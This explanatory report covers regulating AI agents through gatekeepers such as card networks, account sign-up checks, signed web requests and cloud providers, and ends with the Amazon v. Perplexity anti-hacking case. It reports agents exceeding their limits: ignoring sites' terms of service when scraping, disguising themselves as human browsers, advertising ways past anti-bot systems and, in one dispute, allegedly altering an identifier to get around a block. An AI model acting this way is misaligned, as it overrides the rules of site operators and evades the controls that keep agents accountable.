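# Regulating what AI agents act through: payments, accounts, cloud computing and physical devices

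## What AI agents act through, and why regulate there

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software or machines, with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only describes flights to Lisbon, an agent can book one. Companies use agents to write software, process insurance claims and answer customers, and individuals have begun to use them for shopping and household paperwork. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on the subject, places its duties mainly on the firms that build and deploy AI. Another approach is to regulate the other parties whose services and equipment agents use to buy things, open accounts, rent computers and move machinery. These parties can often refuse an agent's request, and a law can require them to do so in certain cases.

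### From text to action

Most current agents are built around a language model, which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The model cannot pay a bill or open a web page by itself. Ordinary software, known as scaffolding, passes data in and out of it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. To search for flights, for example, the model produces a line that names a flight-search tool, a route and a date. The scaffolding recognises the format and sends a matching request to the company that runs the search. That company's computers run the search and return the results, which the scaffolding adds to the model's next input. This process repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

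Some services offer an interface for programs, called an API. Where there is none, helper software can turn the model's output into clicks and keystrokes on the ordinary website. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools, have made these connections much easier to build, according to *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper by the four regulators in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

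Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights from London and three nights in Lisbon for under £700, and gives it access to an email account and a payment card. Authorising an agent to act in someone's name within stated limits, as the user does here, is a delegation. To make the booking, the agent depends on a series of third parties.

| Step | Who could refuse | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
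| Running the agent | The model's provider; the cloud company that rents out the computers | The paying customer; for the model's provider, usually the text going in and out |
| Searching for flights and rooms | Airline, hotel or comparison site | Requests from an internet address, arriving at a certain speed |
| Logging in to the user's airline account | Airline | A correct password, perhaps from an unfamiliar browser |
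| Fetching a confirmation code | Email provider | A program reading the mailbox |
| Paying | Card issuer, card network, the seller's payment company | Card number, seller, amount and time |

Each of them sees only part of what the agent does. The card issuer learns that money went to an airline, but not how the agent chose the flight. The airline can follow the browsing but does not know about the £700 limit. Neither can normally tell which model the agent uses.

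Engineers call the part of a machine that produces movement an actuator. In the regulation of agents, the word can cover anything through which an agent's output changes the world, such as a payment card, an account, a server or a robot. A gatekeeper is the firm or body that runs an actuator and can refuse, limit or record its use. An actuator is a chokepoint if so few gatekeepers run it that their refusal is hard to get around. The airline's website has a gatekeeper but is hardly a chokepoint, since an agent shut out of one airline can try the next. A refusal by the major card networks would be much harder to get around. Displacement occurs when blocked activity moves to another gatekeeper, another country or an unregulated route.

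### Why look outside the model

Rules that apply to a model don't easily cover later changes in how it is used. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the AI Act classifies AI systems largely by their intended use, and general-purpose models by their capabilities, using the amount of computing power used in training as a rough measure. But an agent's risk also depends on its tools, its permissions and the setting it works in, all of which anyone downstream can change. A customer who connects an email agent to a bank account makes the agent more dangerous without changing the model, and the Act's heavier duties may never apply.

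They recount an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. With improved models and better oversight tools, Claude did substantially better in Anthropic's own offices than it had at first. When reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried the same system in their own building, it ran up losses of more than $1,000, ordered live fish and let someone have a PlayStation 5 for nothing. A vending machine is a small sample, but the same software produced very different results in a different setting.

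A gatekeeper's control does not depend on how well the model behaves. A card issuer that declines every payment above £700 will stop an £800 payment whether the instruction came from a careful commercial model, a stolen copy, or a model tricked by hidden text on a web page. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares work on the model to driver training and outside controls to traffic lights and speed cameras; a road system needs both. Yet the AI Act hardly covers the outside firms that supply agents with tools. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act treats these firms as neither model providers nor system providers, and leaves their part mostly to contracts. They recommend looking to law that already governs an agent's surroundings, including financial regulation.

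A serious objection to relying on this layer is that rules on the use of AI cannot by themselves prevent the worst harms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues this for two reasons. The first is that regulators will not find every copy of a model in use, because copies can run on fairly little hardware and people can share or steal them. This has less force against controls on actuators, because a bank can decline a payment without finding the computer that runs the model. The second reason is harder to answer. A model that designs a pathogen or a computer virus may do its damage through the design itself, which people can pass around without any gatekeeper's help. An agent can also get around gatekeepers by breaking into a server. Controls on actuators can limit what an agent does through them, but regulators still need rules on what models can do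 at all.

### What makes a chokepoint usable

The same paper gives four properties that make computing power practical to regulate. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips in big data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speed measured. Its supply is also concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates computing power high on all four properties and trained models low on detectability and quantifiability. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, applied the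 same four properties to payments.

The list needs some care when applied to actuators in general. Detecting an action is easier than detecting that an agent took it. A card network records every payment, but a payment started by an agent can look just like one started by the agent's owner. Chan and colleagues find the obvious tests weak, because CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, are unreliable, and internet addresses change and serve several users at once. Actuators also differ in how easily their use can be measured. Money and rented computing time come in units that a regulator can limit, but a mouse click means little on its own, and Chan and colleagues doubt that tying each click to an identity is feasible.

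Concentration has the best-developed theory, which comes from international relations. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain why global networks so often end up running through a few hubs, when many scholars expected them to spread power around. Newcomers tend to link to whoever already has many links. A service also gains value with each user who joins, and the best-connected members learn the most, which draws in others.

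Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of American and European banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had itself become a hub that banks depended on.

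In Farrell and Newman's account, states with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). States have used SWIFT for both. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, American agencies used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed it into cutting off Iranian banks. These powers match detectability and excludability on the later list, and both come from concentration.

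To control a hub, a state needs jurisdiction over it and institutions that can give it orders. Those institutions may be able to give one kind of order but not another. The United States could make internet companies hand over information but had no comparable institutions for making them exclude others. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has too many buyers and sellers to offer a single point of control. Concentration can also fade. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that more efficient algorithms and new national chip industries could weaken control over computing power.

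### When the law should enlist a gatekeeper

A firm's ability to stop something does not settle whether the law should require it to. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered this question with a focus on lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud with their help. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability was justified, and they apply fairly well to AI agents.

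Kraakman's first condition is serious misconduct that workable penalties on the wrongdoer fail to deter. An agent cannot pay a fine, and its user may be abroad or unknown. Second, the gatekeeper's own incentives must be insufficient. A card issuer that bears fraud losses already has reason to watch for some abuses, so a legal duty adds most where the harm falls on someone else. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer can turn to other suppliers, which makes this a test for displacement. Fourth, detection must come at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, which could be heavy with agents. For example, a website that blocks everything resembling a program may also block a disabled customer's assistive software.

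How much a duty demands depends on the role. A whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing, a bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone supervises a client closely over time. The card issuer in the Lisbon booking could act as a bouncer by enforcing a spending limit. It would have to be a chaperone to judge whether the agent had chosen a sensible flight, and it lacks the information and the relationship to do that.

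### What controls on agents have to do

Even a willing gatekeeper needs the technical means to act. Chan and colleagues call these means "agent infrastructure", defined as systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world, and sort them into three functions. Their scheme covers only some actuators because it is limited to digital settings and excludes the systems that keep an agent running, such as cloud computing.

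Attribution connects an action to someone who can be held responsible for it. A service might verify a user's legal identity and link it to the agent, much as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it when a dispute arises. Certificates could add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can access, but these are only as reliable as the checks behind them. TRUSTe, for example, once sold privacy seals to websites, and a study that Chan and colleagues cite found that sites with a seal were less trustworthy than those without.

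Shaping interactions covers what happens while the agent works. An oversight layer could hold back a payment until the user approves it. An airline could give agents a separate channel and close it in an emergency without locking out human customers. The channel is of little use if agents stay on the ordinary website, so the paper suggests making it faster and less restricted than the human route. It expects this incentive to weaken as agents get better at using ordinary sites.

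The remaining function is to detect and remedy harm, through incident reports and through rollbacks, which undo an action such as a mistaken hotel booking. Rollbacks and oversight layers help even if only a few firms adopt them, but an agent's identity number is useless until other parties recognise it.

### Four questions for any actuator

How much a rule on an actuator can achieve depends on who can refuse the agent, what they can see, what the law requires of them, and where blocked activity goes.

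The power to refuse an agent's action may belong to one firm or to thousands, and in the Lisbon booking a different party held it at nearly every step. Any duty placed on a gatekeeper is limited by the information it receives, since it cannot sensibly enforce a rule about facts it never sees.

The law can require a gatekeeper to refuse service, let it choose, or forbid it to refuse. In 1997, for example, SWIFT had to open its network to institutions it had turned away, after the European Commission found that it held a monopoly. How the law applies to AI agents is often unsettled. The DRCF regulators say that existing UK rules already apply, while Seers (2026) reports that a Bank of England deputy governor says the Bank's frameworks were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

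Displacement can undo a rule that looks sound on the other three counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the argument that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through cloud providers partly obsolete. Something similar happened with file sharing. Copyright owners won their US Supreme Court case against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005, but Zittrain says the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software because newer versions often worked without a central service to shut down. He expected the pressure to shift to the programmers. For agents, that would put the pressure back on model developers.

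## Opening accounts: identity checks and signed agents

The agent that booked the Lisbon trip logged in to its user's existing airline account, so the airline treated it as a known customer with a history and agreed terms rather than as an anonymous visitor. The account held past bookings and saved traveller details, which help an agent whose model retains nothing between sessions. A stored card let the agent spend money without handling the card number. On social networks and marketplaces, an account also lets an agent post, message strangers and leave reviews.

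An agent can use its user's account or register a new one. Using an existing account takes only a password or a browser that is already logged in, and the site may not detect anything unusual. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a login verifies control of an account. A program can use valid credentials as well as a person can. Registering a new account is harder because sites put most of their checks at that step.

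### What sites check at sign-up

*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows Sam, a fictional entrepreneur who wants to sell a piece of software. To buy a domain name, Sam must provide an email address, a password, contact details and a card number, then enter a code sent to a phone. The cloud provider asks for much the same. The authors, who work at a startup, complain that these steps keep agents out of markets, but for the sites they are controls that take little effort to run.

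Each of these checks establishes little. A confirmation email shows that someone can read a mailbox, which an agent with access to it can also do. A phone number costs money, so it limits how many accounts one person can open, but it does not show who typed in the code. CAPTCHAs are no more reliable here than elsewhere. An identity document, often checked against a selfie, ties the account to a named person at registration but does not show who uses it later. Age checks have the same limitation.

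Most websites can choose how much proof of identity to ask for. Banks are an exception because know-your-customer (KYC) rules require them to establish who a customer is before serving them. Sites covered by age laws are another. Since December 2025, for example, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. These duties concern the account holder's identity or age, so an adult who passes the check can hand the account to an AI agent without anyone breaking a rule, unless the site's own terms forbid it.

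Some firms have begun to let an agent use an account before a person claims it. Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic to many websites, introduced temporary accounts of this kind in 2026, which an agent can start using at once.

### How a signed request works

A site that wants to treat agents differently first has to recognise them. Until recently, its two main clues were the user-agent string and the internet address. The user-agent string is a line of text in which a program describes itself, and any other program can copy it. Internet addresses change hands so often that a list of trusted ones is out of date within a week, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

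Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, adds a cryptographic signature to each request an agent makes for a web page. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. The firm that operates the agent generates two linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on the web, normally at a fixed location on a domain it controls. The agent's software uses the private key to compute each signature. The signature has to cover at least the site's domain name and the address of the public key. The request also carries the signature's creation and expiry times.

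When the first such request arrives, the site fetches the public key from the stated address and checks the signature against it. It can keep a copy of the key for later visits. Most sites that use the system leave this work to a company like Cloudflare that already handles their traffic. The signature may be valid or invalid, or the site may be unable to tell, for instance because the address with the key does not respond. The site then decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down, show it different content or block it, and it can log each visit under the operator's address.

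The scheme has some technical weaknesses. A signature that covers only the domain name is valid for any page on that site until it expires, so anyone who intercepts it can reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An operator also can't cancel a stolen key immediately. It can remove the key from its own list, but each site will keep accepting the key until the site's saved copy of the list expires.

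### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding one of the keys at a given address signed the request. If the address belongs to a well-known operator, the signature also shows whose agent is visiting. Meunier and Major are explicit that it shows nothing else, so a site cannot use it to tell whether the operator is honest, the agent is benign or anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under a new one. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

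In the Lisbon case, a signature could show the airline that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which OpenAI customer was behind it or that there was a £700 limit. The airline could not even be sure that a model was involved, because an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* notes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about law, that current protocols can confirm that an agent has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

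Most web traffic carries no signature, and Meunier and Major warn sites not to conclude from a missing signature that a visitor is human, automated or hiding something. A site that admits signed agents and blocks all other suspected programs therefore still has to guess whether each unsigned visitor is a person or a program.

A site's inability to see the user behind an agent matters most when many people share that agent. If one of them uses it to test stolen passwords, the site may have to block the agent for all of them. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) treats agents as intermediaries that hide the user from sites. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that Cloudflare now offers a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The company has also announced a coalition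 to take the problem of delegation to standards bodies, though it has not named the members.

This fix can reduce users' privacy. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to an individual would let sites track them. An identifier for each user raises the same concern, unless it changes from site to site.

### Who signs, and who decides

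Companies used the protocol well before it had official standing. Cloudflare began accepting signatures in July 2025. The IETF, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group that October, and the group adopted the specification on 1 September 2026. The document is intended to become a formal standard but is still a draft, which will expire in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

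Adoption of request signing is uneven. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's traffic, describes the work as experimental and advises sites to keep address checks as their default. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, uses one key for the whole service, so sites cannot yet tell its customers apart. Amazon plans to give them separate keys. Shopify and Vercel have added support for signed requests, and Visa and Mastercard have based their agent payment schemes on the same technology.

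Cloudflare decides which operators join its list of "signed agents", which its customers can use in their security rules. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, end users must direct the agent, the platform it runs on must sign its requests, and the operator must follow Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form. The first signed agents, in August 2025, were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Agent Community, a site for agent developers, objects that Cloudflare also sets traffic thresholds and removes inactive agents, and calls the result both quality control and gatekeeping. Any website could check signatures itself and ignore the list, but a small shop will probably accept its supplier's judgment. The supplier then begins to resemble the hubs that Farrell and Newman described in banking. The AI AGENT Act, a US bill, would instead have agents register with a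 public body, the Federal Trade Commission.

Whether operators sign their agents will depend on what they gain from it. According to a presentation on Google's reCAPTCHA to the IETF working group, security systems associate automation with abuse, so agents are suspect from the start and need special treatment to succeed. Signing can earn them that treatment, but it can also get them blocked. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now blocks by default the bots it classifies as agents on pages of new domains that carry advertisements. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be kept off a page that a disguised agent can reach.

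### Whether agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the broadest survey of what agents do in practice. It covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that sites could use to verify them. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and home or local IP addresses, which made them resemble human visitors. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

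The index also covers robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what automated visitors may read. Six of the 30 agents came with an explicit statement that their crawlers follow it, and 16 had no clear statement on robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of access. The developers of one agent, Browser Use, advertised its ability to get past anti-bot systems.

The researchers took these counts from public documents and correspondence and did not test how the agents behave. Some agents may identify themselves even though no public document mentions it, and others may not behave as their developers promised. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections or comments. The signing figure is also nearly a year old, and Google has since begun to sign.

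Studies of actual behaviour give little reason to think that practice is better than the documents suggest. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) examined the programs that fetch web pages when someone asks an AI assistant a question, and found that OpenAI's and xAI's did not follow robots.txt. Such traffic grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. OpenAI says the rules in robots.txt may not apply because a human starts each fetch, while Anthropic promises to follow them even then. OpenAI has a point, since robots.txt was written for crawlers that work without a user's request. Perplexity similarly compares its assistant to a human assistant running an errand. But unlike a visitor with a browser, the user never sees the page itself, and a publisher who has opted out has no say in whether it is fetched.

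An agent may read a site's rules and still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether agents obey sites' terms when collecting data. OpenAI's GPT retrieved the terms of service 82.8% of the time and robots.txt 100% of the time, but complied only 14.2% of the time. Of the reasons agents gave for scraping sites that explicitly prohibited it, about 70% cited permission in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. When a site's terms and robots.txt conflict, agents may therefore follow whichever is more permissive.

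A site can also try to spot agents that do not announce themselves. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, with 1,000 runs for each agent, and 56 students did the same tasks. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements could distinguish the agents from the students and from one another almost without error. Cloudflare's detection caught one of the seven agents. Some of the agents' behavior was odd. For example, ChatGPT agent pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when it reported running on a Mac.

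The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The classifier was tested on the same seven agents it was trained on, and all the human subjects were undergraduates at one university. Wang and colleagues also expect that future agents may behave more like people, and a developer who wanted to hide an agent could start by slowing down its typing. This kind of detection works best against operators who are not trying to evade it. Some firms have reasons not to disclose their agents. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began partly because Perplexity's Comet browser did not announce when an agent was at work.

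### Proving that a visitor is a person

If a site cannot easily recognise software, it could ask users to prove that they are people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential, which they might keep on a phone. The phone can prove to a site that the credential is valid without revealing whose it is. It also gives each site a different pseudonym, so a site can allow one account per credential, but neither the site nor the issuer can track the holder across the web. The scheme assumes that AI systems cannot pass for people offline or break modern cryptography.

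Such a credential limits how many accounts one person can open, but it does not show that a human being is at the keyboard. Its holder can lend it to an agent, and Adler and colleagues list this among its uses, since people could vouch for assistants that act for them. Someone running a thousand agents could still open only one account per site, or would have to find a thousand people willing to rent out their credentials. Some people would be willing, so expiry dates and renewed checks matter a good deal.

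The best-known deployment is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It has enrolled more than ten million people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to temporarily stop collecting data there after privacy complaints, including about the scanning of minors. World replies that its system does not need to keep the images. But users must trust the device and the people who run it, and they cannot replace a compromised iris as they would a password.

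Another objection is that requiring credentials would exclude people. Those without documents, a suitable phone or a nearby enrolment office would lose access to any site that required a credential, and dissidents may not want to approach a state issuer. Adler and colleagues accept these risks and recommend letting people choose among several issuers. That helps, but it also weakens the limit on accounts, because someone who can enrol with five issuers can hold five credentials.

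Cloudflare and the browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a more modest check, according to a June report (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). Their protocol, PACT, is meant to verify that traffic is legitimate, rather than human, without tracking users. This aim fits an argument Cloudflare has made elsewhere, that sites need to know about visitors' intent and behaviour because they welcome some bots and have trouble with some humans. The argument is persuasive for a shop, which mainly wants honest customers, but less so for a forum or an online petition, where the number of distinct people matters.

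### Whether an AI system could hold the account itself

Sign-up checks assume that a person or company is responsible for each account. Some legislators want to make this explicit in law. House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system earned or managed would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers. It lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026. Idaho enacted a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024.

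These measures change little for now, since software is not a legal person in any American state. The Ohio bill also would not stop an agent from opening an account in its user's name. It would mainly matter if someone later tried to leave an agent in charge of its own money.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that company law already permits something close to this. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, he described a person who sets up a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving a company with no members. The company is still a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and hold accounts as the program directs. A widely used model statute dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 days,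 but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override.

Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and doubted that courts would let founders use a gap in the statutes to create artificial persons. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought the method would work and was alarmed by it. He expected that criminals would find such companies useful and that states competing for incorporation fees would be slow to ban them. No court has settled the question. The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers might not settle it either, because in Bayern's design the program holds no office and the company only follows its output.

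A company of this kind could still have trouble opening a bank account, because American banks generally have to identify a human who controls the company first, and it would have nobody to name. It could instead keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone can create without an identity check.

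## Amazon v. Perplexity: may a website shut out a customer's agent?

An agent that shops or books travel usually uses a person's account. That person has agreed to this, but the company that runs the site may not have. Amazon objected in 2025, when customers began using an agent made by the start-up Perplexity to shop in their Amazon accounts. The resulting lawsuit led to the first federal appeals ruling on how the main US anti-hacking statute applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

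### How Comet's assistant shops

Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent, the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith's opinion for the appeal court, describes how the Assistant works. When a customer asks it to find a phone charger, for example, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, a new page loads, and the process repeats.

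Amazon's servers therefore communicate only with the customer's browser. Smith took the clearest account of this from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a friend-of-the-court brief that the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and it repeated this once the Assistant began shopping there. The dispute centred on Comet's user-agent string. Amazon could have recognised and blocked the Assistant if the string had shown when an agent was active, but Perplexity chose not to include that information. Amazon did detect and block the Assistant at one point, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the string to get back in.

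Amazon and Perplexity also disagree about Amazon's motives. Amazon cites the security of customers' accounts and says the Assistant makes shopping worse because it may not choose the best price or delivery option. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Perplexity's view that Amazon wants to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. In November of that year, after sending a cease-and-desist letter, it sued Perplexity in a federal court in California. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms of service, but its legal claims were based on hacking law.

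### Access and authorisation

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to deal with intrusions into government computers and those holding financial or national security data. It later extended the Act to any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which covers practically every commercial website. Violating the Act is a crime, and victims can also sue. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information as a result, and thereby caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. California has a similar statute, the CDAFA.

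Of the first two requirements, access concerns who entered the computer, and authorisation concerns whether they had permission. A customer who logs in to Amazon and a thief who uses the customer's password both access its computers, but only the customer has authorisation. Perplexity's agent had the customer's permission but not Amazon's, and an older case suggested that the customer's permission was not enough.

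That case was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power ran a site that brought together a person's contacts from several social networks. As part of a promotion, and with its users' agreement, it caused messages to be sent within Facebook to their friends. Power carried on after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored them. If Amazon is in Facebook's position, the precedent looks very strong.

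Perplexity could point to *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search, although his department's policy forbade such searches. The Court held that he had not broken the Act, because a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer system, and a rule about the purpose of the visit does not change that. The Court also described access as entering the system, and that description later helped Perplexity more than anything else in the decision.

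In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a California district court considered a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to users during ordinary browsing and passed it to a company. The judge declined to apply the CFAA because the extension did not itself communicate with Meta's servers. Comet's screenshots are similar because they copy pages that Amazon has already sent to the customer. But the Assistant also acts on the page, so it causes requests to Amazon that the customer might never have made.

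### The injunction of March 2026

Along with its complaint, Amazon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the disputed conduct while a case continues. To get one, a party must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer lasting harm in the meantime, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that it was a close call, then granted the injunction in a short order on 9 March 2026.

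Chesney followed *Power Ventures*. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through Comet, entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and that it sent private account information to its own servers. Amazon met the $5,000 requirement largely through the many staff hours spent on tools to detect and block Comet. On that reasoning, what a site spends to keep an agent out can help it sue the agent's maker.

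The order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, it also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained and certify that it had complied. The order did not take effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and two Ninth Circuit judges then suspended it, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 17 March.

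The weak point of Chesney's order was that it went almost straight to authorisation without explaining why it treated Perplexity, rather than the customer, as the party that had entered Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls calling the decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to agents.

### The appeal ruling of August 2026

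One of the three judges who heard the appeal in June worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). On 4 August the panel cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court.

Smith began with the text of the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The word refers to people and companies, so it does not cover the Assistant, which is a tool. That alone would not clear Perplexity, because a hacker who uses a password-guessing program is liable for what the program does. Smith still had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers.

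The panel concluded that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots from the customer's browser and sent instructions back, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The customer was the one who entered Amazon's system, in the sense used in *Van Buren*, with the Assistant's help. *Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on authorisation. Smith did not treat *BrandTotal* as a match, since the Assistant does more than passively collect data.

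The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, supported the same result. It applies in civil cases under the CFAA too, because the statute's words must mean the same thing there as in a prosecution. If Perplexity was violating the CFAA, customers who told the Assistant to shop on Amazon might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the crime. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose customers to that liability.

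Their treatment of the California statute is less convincing. CDAFA also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity is a legal person, and an instruction from its servers to click a button on Amazon's site looks quite like causing input. Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader but said the question was still who accesses the computer or causes the access. He concluded that this was the user, without explaining why it could not also be Perplexity.

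Amazon also had trouble proving harm. The panel thought a worse shopping experience was too abstract a harm, and was unsure how much customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. Amazon's evidence on security was weak, because only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. An injunction would also have limited consumer choice and a new technology.

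### Whether the ruling protects an agent on the provider's servers

The judges predicted who would probably win under two statutes, based on the evidence filed so far. As the law firm ZwillGen notes, they did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation. They also did not decide whether it could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as trespass). Smith left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers.

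Many agents already work differently from Comet: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer instead of the customer's browser. If such an agent shops on Amazon, the requests come from the provider's machine, possibly while the customer's laptop is off, so the main fact behind the August ruling is missing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), written by lawyers for both kinds of client, warns that agents carry more legal risk if they do not relay their traffic through the user's computer. If a court found that the provider had accessed the site, it would have to decide whether that access was authorised, and *Power Ventures* still favours a site that has expressly refused.

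The provider could still win. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on the ruling, cites *Cablevision*, in which the court held that customers of a video recording service made the copies themselves because they pressed the button. By analogy, the person who sets an agent's task could be the one who accesses the site, wherever the computer is. Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), which favors the website. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and, as Goldman reads the unclear facts, relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software.

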